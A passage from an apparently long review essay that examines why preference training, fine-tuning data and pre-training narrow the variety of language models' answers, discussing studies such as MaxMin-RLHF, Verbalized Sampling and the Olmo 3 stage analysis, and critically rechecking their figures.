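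They tested this version on two small models, measuring the divergence between each model's relative probabilities for pairs of replies and the reward model's preferences. The divergence was 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF, and 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. But the entropy of the output was also lower, at 0.79 against 1.05 for the Llama model, so matching the judges' preferences more closely did not make these models' output more varied. Entropy figures this small for replies of a hundred tokens or more are probably averages per token, which makes them a weak measure of the variety of ideas.

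### One reward for several groups

Preference matching reproduces the preferences the reward model has learned, which may not be those of any actual group of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that a single reward model trained on several groups' comparisons learns a weighted average of their preferences. Suppose two thirds of the raters choose the river 80% of the time and the rest choose it 20% of the time. Together they choose it 60% of the time, which gives a learned reward gap of 0.41. The first group's own gap is 1.39 and the second's is −1.39, so the learned gap is too small for the first group and has the wrong sign for the second.

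Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the mismatch for a group cannot fall below a certain level, even with unlimited comparisons. This minimum rises as the group's share of the ratings shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, meaning that no single reward can serve every group.

They illustrate this with film reviews. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while a minority wanted short ones and did not care about sentiment. A model trained on the single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it short, even though a short, positive review would have pleased everyone.

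Chakraborty and colleagues propose an alternative that sorts raters into groups by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the assistant to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. They report better results than with existing methods on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. The method aims for fairness, which need not produce variety. If every group finds the same bland compromise tolerable, the method could give it to all users.

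### A liking for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters favour conventional answers, which they call typicality bias. This bias would operate even if all raters had the same tastes. They infer it from psychological findings that people tend to like things more when they have seen them before (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process.

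They use a base model's probability for an answer as the measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

R(y) = true quality + α ln Q(y)

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Here α is the strength of the bias, and Q is both the base model and the reference model. Substituting this into the formula for P* gives

P*(y) ∝ Q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( true quality / β )

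When answers are equally good, the second factor is constant, so the best distribution is the reference distribution raised to a power above one and rescaled. With α equal to β, the power is 2. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that two users get the same answer rises from 0.46 to 0.65. At a power of 5, the first answer's share is about 97%.

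Under the ratio rule, equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions. With typicality bias, equally good answers no longer earn equal rewards, because the more common answer earns extra reward for being common. Their proportions therefore shift toward the common answer, and a weak KL penalty makes the shift larger.

Like MARA, however, the formula applies to texts rather than ideas. Suppose 600 river sentences and 100 weaver sentences each have a probability of 0.001. Squaring these probabilities leaves the sentences equally likely, so rivers still outnumber weavers six to one. The bias narrows the range of ideas only if individual wordings of common ideas are also more probable than those of rarer ideas. This is automatically true for one-word answers, but someone would have to check whether it holds for stories.

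### How large the bias is

HelpSteer, a public dataset, contains separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to test whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

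When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one won about 59% of the time. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Estimates from all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness, were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and computed the answers' probabilities with five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, since most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings to hold constant. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of them, UltraFeedback, so that result doesn't measure human taste.

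The estimate of 0.57 is per unit of *average* log-probability per token, but the power formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the equivalent α is 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the power is then only 1.06, which would raise a share of 0.6 in the earlier example to 0.61. Using 0.57 without this conversion would wrongly give a power of 6.7. The converted estimate does give a power of 6.7 if β is 0.001. The measured bias is therefore compatible with almost no narrowing or with near-total collapse, depending on the length of the answers and the strength of the penalty.

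The formula also assumes that raters prefer answers typical of the model that training starts from. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, but RLHF usually starts from an SFT model. If the base and SFT models favour different answers, the typicality bonus could partly offset the SFT model's preferences instead of sharpening them.

Later papers have mostly restated the finding. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), for example, cites it as an explanation for the loss of diversity in preference training. No independent estimate from new human ratings seems to have appeared yet.

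### Are familiar answers simply better?

Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in quality. One may be clearer or better organised, and a base model will often assign clear, well-formed text a higher probability. Raters may therefore prefer the more probable answer because it is more helpful rather than because it is familiar. To isolate a preference for familiar text, researchers would also have to match the pairs on clarity and organisation, which would probably shrink the estimate of α by an unknown amount.

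*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested two methods for making stories less predictable, using two families of small models. Both methods also produced broken stories, often enough to fail a quality threshold that the researchers had set in advance. A judge who marks down such stories may be objecting to their incoherence rather than their unpredictability.

The same study tested whether post-training makes models favour predictable writing when they act as judges, which matters because models increasingly supply the comparisons. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing as judges. It did change their judgements in other ways, such as making them favour longer stories. Human raters' preferences can't be inferred from these judgements, but the results show that a model can write predictably without preferring predictable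 writing.

Ratings can also reward originality, depending on who gives them. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examines a reward model trained to prefer experts' edited versions of AI-written passages over the originals. Passages it scored higher were more likely to contain expressions that human readers judged creative (odds ratio 1.30). This is a counterexample to the idea that all reward models favour conventional writing, but it is not evidence about typical ones, because expert editing is very different from ordinary crowd rating.

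Kirk and colleagues' selection test is also some evidence against this view. They kept only the summary that their reward model scored highest out of each sixteen, and variety across posts did not fall. A strong typicality bonus should have reduced it by favouring stock phrasing. But this kind of selection favours high-scoring text less strongly than full training does.

Human ratings cannot explain all narrowing. GX-Chen and colleagues trained models to output 1 or 2, using a simple rule instead of human ratings to assign rewards, and the models nearly always settled on one number. Any narrowing present after SFT also arose before raters' comparisons entered the training.

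### Reward models where people disagree

The best data on how people rate replies to open requests come from *Artificial Hivemind*. For 50 of their 100 test requests, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings of each of 15 replies and 25 judgements on each of 10 pairs of replies, for a total of 31,250 annotations. Annotators often disagreed about which reply was better, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly over all the options.

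The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from 6 leading reward models, 4 model judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score for a reply was the probability it assigned to that reply. All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less closely on replies of similar quality and on replies that divided the annotators. This held for several ways of selecting these subsets.

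Jiang and colleagues interpret this as reward models failing to give equal scores to different answers that are equally good. Training then pushes the assistant towards whichever answer scored higher.

However, part of the drop in correlation is a statistical effect. When replies have nearly the same true quality, noise in the ratings can account for most of the difference between their average scores. If individual ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about one point, an average of 25 ratings still has a standard error of 0.2, which could exceed the real differences between the replies. Even a perfect reward model would correlate poorly with human averages for such replies.

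The correlations alone also don't show which answers the reward models overrate. To support typicality bias, the models would have to overrate common ideas relative to rare ones with the same human rating.

### Collecting ratings that keep the disagreement

One response to these problems is to change the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends recording each annotator's judgement separately. It also recommends rating answers individually as well as in pairs, because a forced choice hides how close the decision was. A reward model could then learn that two answers are tied.

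*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four candidate replies to their own prompts and to prompts that everyone shared. The choices on the shared prompts reveal where people disagree.

The candidate replies matter as much as the people who rate them. The dataset's creators found that ordinary temperature sampling produced too few replies reflecting traditional values or a concern with survival, so people who held those values had little to choose from. They report that correcting this shortage helped models learn those values, as well as the secular and self-expressive values that models usually reflect. This result concerns whose values a model can learn, and does not establish that users asking for a metaphor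 would get more varied ones. A developer who pools all 233,000 comparisons into one reward model would still average over people who disagree.

Other methods adjust how training uses the comparisons. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one by Chung and colleagues that gives more weight to unusual answers, and another, CRPO, that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Both deliberately counteract raters' tastes, so they could help even if typicality bias is real. But they need some unusual answers among the candidates for comparison, which often come from the SFT model. If that model nearly always writes about rivers, raters will mostly be comparing answers about rivers.

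## The view that fine-tuning data narrows answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training, so a model may already give similar answers when preference training begins. Fine-tuning data could cause this because SFT teaches a model to copy the mix of answers in its examples. If three examples answer a request for a metaphor about time, two with a river and one with a thief, the best fit gives the river a probability of two thirds. With a single example that uses a river, that probability is 1. Real models generalise between similar requests, so the variety across all similar examples matters too. Examples written by thousands of people would probably vary a lot, but examples generated by one or two other models might not.

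### Three training lines from one base model

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who followed Olmo 3 through its training stages. Olmo 3's developers trained one base model of 7 billion parameters in three ways. The Think line produces a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and the Instruct line produces a model that answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model, in six versions with different rewards. Including the base model, that makes 13 checkpoints.

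The researchers sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and value-laden questions. They removed any chain of thought and scored the final answers for variety of wording (EAD), difference in meaning (embedding distance), contradiction (NLI) and the effective number of distinct answers (Vendi). The table shows how much each stage changed the embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

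| Task | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Left | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL | Left | RL-Zero: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 | 93 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 | 100 |
| Value-laden questions | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 | 95 |
| General requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | 52 | −61 | −2 | −1 | 35 | 89 |
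| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26 | 71 |
| School mathematics | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 | 95 |

Think and Instruct used the same training methods in the same order but different data. Two teacher models, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of Think's approximately 2.3 million SFT examples. Many mathematics prompts came with up to 16 different answers. According to *Olmo 3*, QwQ wrote most of the programming answers and DeepSeek-R1 answered the general chat prompts. Think therefore learned to write stories and give advice mainly from one model, DeepSeek-R1.

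Instruct's SFT data had about 2.2 million examples without chains of thought. Karouzos and colleagues say these came from multiple sources, but the ones they name are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all from OpenAI. The comparison is therefore between two teachers from two developers and several from one developer, which is a weak test of whether broader data helps.

### Where the variety was lost

On average, Think lost most of its variety at SFT, while Instruct lost less at SFT and more at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data influences which training stage the narrowing happens in.

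However, Instruct's SFT did not start from the base model. It started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 points. The loss of 38 is therefore a loss of 62 from SFT on one dataset, followed by a gain of 24 when SFT on another made answers more varied. This is better evidence for the influence of data than the original comparison, because the method was the same both times. But retraining a narrowed model on almost any new data might make its answers somewhat more varied, and the study has no run that would rule this out.

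The gain was also small where users most want variety. On stories, Instruct's SFT recovered only 12% of the variety that Think's SFT had removed. On general requests, it removed a little more, although the paper's text says that Think's SFT checkpoint was less varied on every task. Instruct's large losses at DPO were on summaries, most of the mathematics, predicting what code does, and questions built around common misconceptions. On stories, value-laden questions and general requests, both lines had lost about half their variety or more by the end of SFT, and DPO removed at most another 11 points.

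DPO removed 37% of the variety that Instruct still had, but only 11% of what Think still had. The researchers suggest that DPO did little to Think because little variety remained, but this can only be part of the explanation, since the effect on Think was smaller even in proportion. The two models' DPO data also differed. Think's data paired a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Instruct's data also included longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

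No person rated Think's preference pairs, and its answers had lost most of their variety before DPO, so human raters cannot have narrowed them directly. Raters could have done so indirectly if the teacher models had picked up human tastes in their own preference training.

Neither Think nor Instruct used a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* says the penalty was dropped to allow freer updates, and reports that this caused no instability. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the freer updates let Think recover answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. But Instruct was also trained without the penalty, and its answers narrowed. The study included no runs with a penalty, so it does not show what effect one would have had.

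The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, which shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow answers. But reinforcement learning also changed these models much less. GPT-4.1 mini compared their stories with the base model's and chose each about half the time. Rewards for mathematics or code do little to change how a model writes stories, so the variety of these stories is weak evidence about training that does improve stories.

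Think and Instruct ended with 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Users only see the final model, so on average the choice between these two datasets made little difference to them. Karouzos and colleagues likewise write that data determined when and how sharply variety fell but not the level it reached. Answers written by people, or by models from many developers, might lead to a different level, but they didn't test that in any of the three lines.

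### Answering without a chain of thought

Think's answers might be alike because working through a problem leads to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues put an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, which made the model answer without reasoning first. They report that variety did not recover on any task.

Their results table contradicts this for summaries. Without the chain of thought, the diversity of Think's summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For news summaries it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. Quality also fell. GPT-4.1 mini rated Think's news summaries above the reference summaries 98% of the time with the chain of thought and 50% without it, so much of the added variety may have come from bad summaries.

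The view that fine-tuning data narrows answers holds up better for open requests. Removing the chain of thought recovered 13% of the lost variety on stories, 5% on general requests and 3% on value-laden questions. A provider would therefore add little variety by switching a reasoning model to direct answers.

The researchers take the result to mean that the training data changed the model's weights in a way that narrows its answers. The test supports the claim that the narrowing comes from the weights, but it cannot show whether the data or the training method caused it. The test also forced the model into a format it had not been trained to use.

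### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Some of the variety in a base model's replies consists of mistakes, and losing those does no harm. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among all 16 replies and among only the correct ones. If diversity falls just as much among the correct replies, they have become more alike, but if it hardly falls, training has mainly removed errors.

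The share of the fall in diversity that came from removing incorrect answers varied widely by task. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Instruct's diversity fell from 0.411 to 0.093 across all programs but only from 0.123 to 0.091 among correct ones, so about a tenth of the fall remained among correct programs. The share remaining among correct answers was 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval, where replies must follow checkable rules about format.

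For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the paper's text gives 38%, but the averages in its table work out to more than 60%. The programs' structure also points to substantial narrowing on MBPP, where structural diversity among correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, the same measure fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

The base model is a weak baseline in the HumanEval comparison because at most 18% of its attempts were correct. Its correct programs therefore come mainly from the easiest problems, which may allow fewer different solutions.

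Of the six tasks, IFEval is the most like open writing, because many different texts can satisfy the same rules. Its result suggests that good stories and good advice have also become more alike, but the study could not measure this directly because no program can mark a story as correct. On stories, Think's embedding distance fell by 63%. GPT-4.1 mini chose Think's stories over the base model's 97% of the time, so some of the base model's variety was probably bad writing.

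*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures "effective semantic diversity", which counts only variety among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Models after preference training, especially reinforcement learning, often looked less varied than SFT or base models on measures that ignored quality, but were more varied when the threshold was applied.

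*Olmo 3* reports a similar pattern in mathematics. DPO lowered the Think model's entropy, but the model became more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts.

These results do not measure how often two users get the same answer. Suppose a base model writes 100 replies, of which 36 are usable, three on each of twelve ideas. A trained model writes 95 usable replies, 81 on the idea of rivers and one on each of fourteen other ideas. Someone collecting ideas from all 100 replies would prefer the trained model, which gives fifteen usable ideas against twelve. But two people who each receive one usable reply get the same idea 73% of the time from the trained model and 8% of the time from the base model. Preference training can therefore increase the number of usable ideas a model produces and still make users' answers more alike.

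### The same data under different methods

In the Olmo 3 lines, each stage changes both the data and the training method. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) came closer to holding the data constant. It used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one end of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, the researchers trained separate copies of a model towards each end. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with RLHF on Llama-3.1.

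With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the trained side when the prompt asked for no particular view. With SFT, they chose it on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, and to answers in the models' own words. It also appeared in models that originally leaned the other way.

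The models also became worse at giving the opposing view when asked for it, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Users may therefore be unable to get a different perspective by asking. Extra training on matching answers to perspectives restored much of this ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

One-sided data can thus narrow a model's answers under any of the three methods. But the researchers made the data one-sided on purpose, so any method that worked would have moved the model towards the trained side. Commercial fine-tuning data mixes many sources and aims, so the experiment does not show how much such data narrows answers.

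### Teachers in common

Shared fine-tuning data could also explain why models from different developers give similar answers. Dierking and colleagues used SFT to train models from three developers, and all of them moved to the same side when trained on the same answers. Developers who use the same teacher model could unintentionally produce a milder version of this effect.

The way developers sample a teacher's answers can narrow a student's answers further. Suppose a teacher completes "Time is a" with "river" 60% of the time, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 10%. A developer collects training answers at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.9. The temperature raises the share of "river" to 69%, and top-p then removes "weaver", which leaves 73% "river" and 27% "thief". Every student that copies this mix and answers users at the same settings will say "river" 80% of the time.

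Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want variety to use several teachers with different training. This should make each model's answers more varied, but it may not increase variety across all users. Suppose one teacher always uses a river as its metaphor and another always uses a thief. If two companies with equal numbers of users each copy a different teacher, each company's users all get the same metaphor, and two users chosen at random from both companies match half the time. If both companies copy an even mix of the two teachers, each model varies its answers, but two random users still match half the time. Using more teachers adds variety across all users only if they bring in answers that users were not already getting from another model.

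Olmo 3's developers relied heavily on other companies' models. They used them for SFT answers and DPO pairs, and used Qwen3 32B to score general chat answers during reinforcement learning, where chat made up about a fifth of the Think line's prompts. They filtered out SFT examples that mentioned other model developers, which removes the most obvious traces of a teacher model but not the metaphors the teacher uses most often.

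Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared teachers in a more controlled way in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They had models answer about 15,000 prompts from a public dataset that already included human answers. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones and overlapped more in wording. The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama-3.1 models on answers from people, from a single Llama model, or from four models by different developers.

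The main measure was perplexity, which is 1 if a model predicts every token of a text with certainty and rises as the text becomes less predictable to it. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, originally had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own answers. The original model's perplexity was 1.26 on answers from a version trained on one source model, 1.38 on those from a version trained on four, and 2.68 on those from a version trained on human answers. The larger model showed the same order when its source models were of similar size. Using four source models therefore prevented the slight narrowing seen with one, but training on human answers raised perplexity far more.

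Perplexity is an indirect measure of variety, since a model that opened every reply with the same odd sentence would also produce text with high perplexity under the original model. The single teacher was always a Llama model, so the comparison confounds the number of teachers with whether a model learns from its own family. A single teacher from another developer would have helped separate the two. Both models had already been trained as assistants before the experiment.

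Neither *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* nor the Olmo 3 stage study tested whether models that share a teacher agree with one another more than models with different teachers. Jiang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which could come from shared training answers or from shared web text. Shared teachers are a plausible cause of agreement between different developers' models. There is good evidence that developers rely on them, but very little on how much agreement they cause.

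### Why earlier studies blamed other stages

The losses at each stage come from one model family at one size, sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on the base model. Its diversity was on average 11% lower at 0.6 than at the recommended settings, which is far too small a difference to explain a loss of 62%.

They did not report the same check for the trained models, although a low temperature may affect those models' answers more. For example, a temperature of 0.6 would leave two answers equally likely if a base model gave them equal probability, but would change a trained model's split of 80% and 20% to 91% and 9%. The chance that two users get the same answer from the trained model would then rise from 0.68 to 0.84. Some of the measured gap between base and trained models could therefore come from the sampling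 temperature. Its effect on the comparison between stages is harder to predict.

Earlier studies traced the narrowing to different training stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO in story writing, O'Mahony and colleagues blamed the reward step in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues blamed SFT in reasoning. Guo and colleagues found that SFT had little effect on diversity.

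Differences in SFT data could reconcile these findings. SFT on answers from one or two teacher models would remove most of the variety, while SFT on varied answers would preserve most of it until preference training, which can then remove it. The summarisation study by Kirk and colleagues fits this account, since its SFT data consisted of summaries written by Reddit users, and the model's summaries of the same post became much more alike during RLHF. But those experiments also differed from the work on Olmo 3 in their models, tasks and algorithms, any of which could explain why the drop came at a later stage.

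## The view that narrowing begins in pre-training

A base model may learn favourite answers from its pre-training text but show them only after later training has taught it to reply like an assistant. A sharp drop in variety at SFT therefore does not prove that the fine-tuning data caused it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences the base model already has, rather than introducing new ones.

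Their first evidence comes from checkpoints after pre-training. They sampled fifty replies to each of the 100 test requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, using the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of two Tülu 3 and two Olmo 3 models. In the Olmo 3 models, the average cosine similarity was already about 0.80 after SFT and rose only to about 0.83. In the Tülu 3 models, it rose from 0.71 and 0.73 to just over 0.80, and nearly all of the increase came at DPO. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 between replies with different ideas, so the Tülu 3 models may not have repeated ideas much until DPO.

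The requests that drew the most similar replies after SFT also did so after DPO and RLVR, with rank correlations between 0.870 and 0.994. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the later stages raise similarity overall without changing which requests draw the most similar replies. But the ranking could also be stable because some requests allow fewer good answers than others, which training doesn't change. The comparison starts at SFT because base models need special prompting to answer requests, so it cannot show whether SFT or pre-training produced the similarity.

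### Preferences that only some prompts bring out

A base model's answer depends on the kind of text the prompt resembles. Suppose the model treats "Time is a" as equally likely to come from a list of familiar sayings, where "river" follows 90% of the time, or from a poem, where "river" follows 10% of the time. It will then answer "river" half the time. If fine-tuning teaches the model to answer every request in the style of the list, it will answer "river" 90% of the time, even if no fine-tuning example mentions time or rivers. The chance that two users both get "river" rises from 25% to 81%.

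Fortier and colleagues looked for such hidden preferences in three base models. They had each model complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and did the same for nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With this bare prompt the completions varied, and Llama 3.1 compared time to a worm and a rubber band, among other things. Placing three well-known metaphors before the prompt made the completions more alike. Opening with "Sure! Happy to help.", as an assistant might, made them even more alike.

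The table shows what each base model most often compared the topic to when given the assistant-style opening. The last column shows the most common comparisons from a copy of Llama 3.1 that the researchers fine-tuned on a small dataset.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% | River |
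| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% | Photograph |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% | Shadow |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% | Map |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% | Compass |

Time was the only topic for which a single image accounted for most completions in every model. The results also depended heavily on the example metaphors. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 82% of its completions after three common metaphors and in 27% after three coherent but less familiar ones. With the less familiar ones, 71% of completions used neither a river nor a thief. Examples about nature led to images such as mist, seeds and fog.

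The model follows a run of clichés with another cliché, and a run of fresher metaphors with something fresher. It learned both patterns in pre-training. The experiment shows that a base model can converge on a river without fine-tuning, but not why fine-tuning should bring out that pattern instead of the more varied one.

The assistant-style opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", might also lead a base model to imitate the repetitive answers of earlier assistants. Pre-training data for base models trained since ChatGPT's release probably includes many web pages that quote chatbots, and the opening is a strong cue for such pages. If the model is imitating those answers, the narrowing began in the earlier assistants' training. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pre-training text may have contained more assistant-style writing. But imitation is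 unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the well-known metaphors also made the answers converge and contained no such cue.

### What a small fine-tuning set can change

In a more direct test, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on data that could not supply the favourite images. The data included 950 examples from LIMA, a small curated collection of requests and answers that contains no metaphors, and 30 requests for metaphors whose answers avoided the five studied topics and the images expected for them. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each of the five topics.

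The model still had a clear favourite image for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the favourite appeared in 39% of replies. Nothing in the fine-tuning data linked time to rivers, so the model must have learned that link in pre-training. This is the best evidence for the view, with the small reservation that Claude wrote the 30 added metaphors, which may have passed on some of an assistant's style even without the images.

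The favourites after fine-tuning did not all match the base model's, however. With the assistant-style opening, which the researchers chose to imitate SFT's effect, the base model preferred a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After fine-tuning, the favourites were a photograph, a map and a compass. Pre-training may have made all of these images available, but fine-tuning affected which one the model preferred. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations and that different prompts or training data expose different ones.

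#### Adding one example

In separate training runs, the researchers then added a single metaphor for each topic, with the request worded as in the later test. When the added metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of replies, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. They also tried implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake, but the model did not adopt any of them from one example.

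This result changed when the researchers included more copies of the time metaphor. The model began to favour the sandwich metaphor after five to seven copies, which is still less than 1% of the training examples. The claim that SFT cannot introduce a new favourite therefore holds only for very rare examples. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one example is a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never appear in their fine-tuning data.

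The food examples also had an effect when the model did not copy them. Fortier and colleagues repeated the experiment but updated all of the model's parameters, instead of the small added set they had trained before. No reply used a food image, but the favourite's share fell from 79% to 32% for nostalgia and from 57% to 39% for time. It also fell for the other three topics, though two of those drops were only four points, which could be chance with 100 replies. One odd example may teach a model to be less conventional without teaching it a particular image. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that more diverse fine-tuning data might not directly solve the problem.

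Parikh found a possible case of a full-scale training run introducing a new most common answer. When asked to pick any word, the Olmo 3.1 32B base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After SFT, it gave that answer 14% of the time, more often than any other. The word occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, and a simulated random-word tool in the data returns it more often than any other word. The link between the data and the answer is only a correlation, and the base model might have given the word in response to a different prompt. Two smaller models, Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, never gave it in 50 attempts at any stage.

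### Base models compared with assistants

If most of the narrowing happened in pre-training, base models should be nearly as predictable as the assistants built from them. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found large differences between Llama 3.1 base models and versions with four kinds of further training. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base models chose much more evenly. But 7 was already their most common answer, and further training made it far more common.

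West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that knew their probabilities and always searched the likeliest place. A perfectly unpredictable player would escape about 85% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 76% of the time, which fell to 53% after Tülu's SFT stage and to 33% after the full Tülu training. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the trained models' poems more pleasant.

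*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) studied variety between simulated people. In one task, models named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice for each simulated person, so the researchers could compare differences between simulated people with each one's own inconsistency. Models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts without it, and no model was as diverse as real people.

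Four of this study's five comparisons are between a model that has had SFT and one that has also had preference training. Only the fifth, between Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, includes a base model. People often cite the study as a comparison of base models with assistants, but its results are mainly evidence that preference training narrows answers further.

#### Which answer, and how often

A base model can give much more varied answers than an assistant and still have the same most common answer. Parikh tested this by giving the 96 one-word prompts from the census to open models at each training stage. The Olmo 3.1 32B base model gave the deployed models' most common answer 23% of the time, and its SFT checkpoint did so 54% of the time. Part of that increase came from learning to answer the question at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities the models assigned to about six popular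 answers in each category.

Among these candidates, the base models ranked the deployed models' favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For the 32B model, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but SFT raised the favourite's share of the candidates' combined probability from 44% to 58%. So for one-word answers, pre-training seems largely to determine the favourite, and later training makes it more dominant. The test would miss cases in which a base model preferred an answer outside the shortlist.

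Models' choices of random numbers do not follow this pattern. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability of each number directly instead of estimating it from samples. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model was further from an even spread over the numbers 1 to 30. Only three pairs kept the same most likely number. Gemma 3 4B, for example, gave 17 a probability of about 3% before tuning and more than 99.9% afterwards, while Qwen3-1.7B's most likely number changed from 17 to 15, which the tuned model gave almost every time.

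Some of the models' habits also seem to appear only after tuning. Base models chose 10 and 20 slightly more often than chance, but tuned models almost never chose them. Base models already avoided 1 and 30, and tuned models avoided them almost completely. The tuned models had usually been through other training stages besides SFT, so these results don't show which stage was responsible.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, reach a conclusion closer to that of Fortier and colleagues. They gave 15 random-choice tasks to OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models and started each reply with one of 100 phrases, some playful and some formal. The base models' choices depended heavily on the phrase. After SFT, a model made nearly the same choices whatever the phrase, and these closely matched the base model's choices after one particular phrase. The researchers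 compare this to a crystal growing from a seed.

However, they picked the matching phrase after seeing the SFT model's outputs. With 100 varied patterns to search, at least one may be close by luck, especially for a die with six outcomes. They found no matching phrase for one-word metaphors about time. Ansari, by contrast, used a single prompt format for the base models, which may partly explain why their most common answers looked unrelated to those after tuning. Neither study shows that anyone can predict a tuned model's most common number from its base model in advance.

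### Where this view and the fine-tuning-data view disagree

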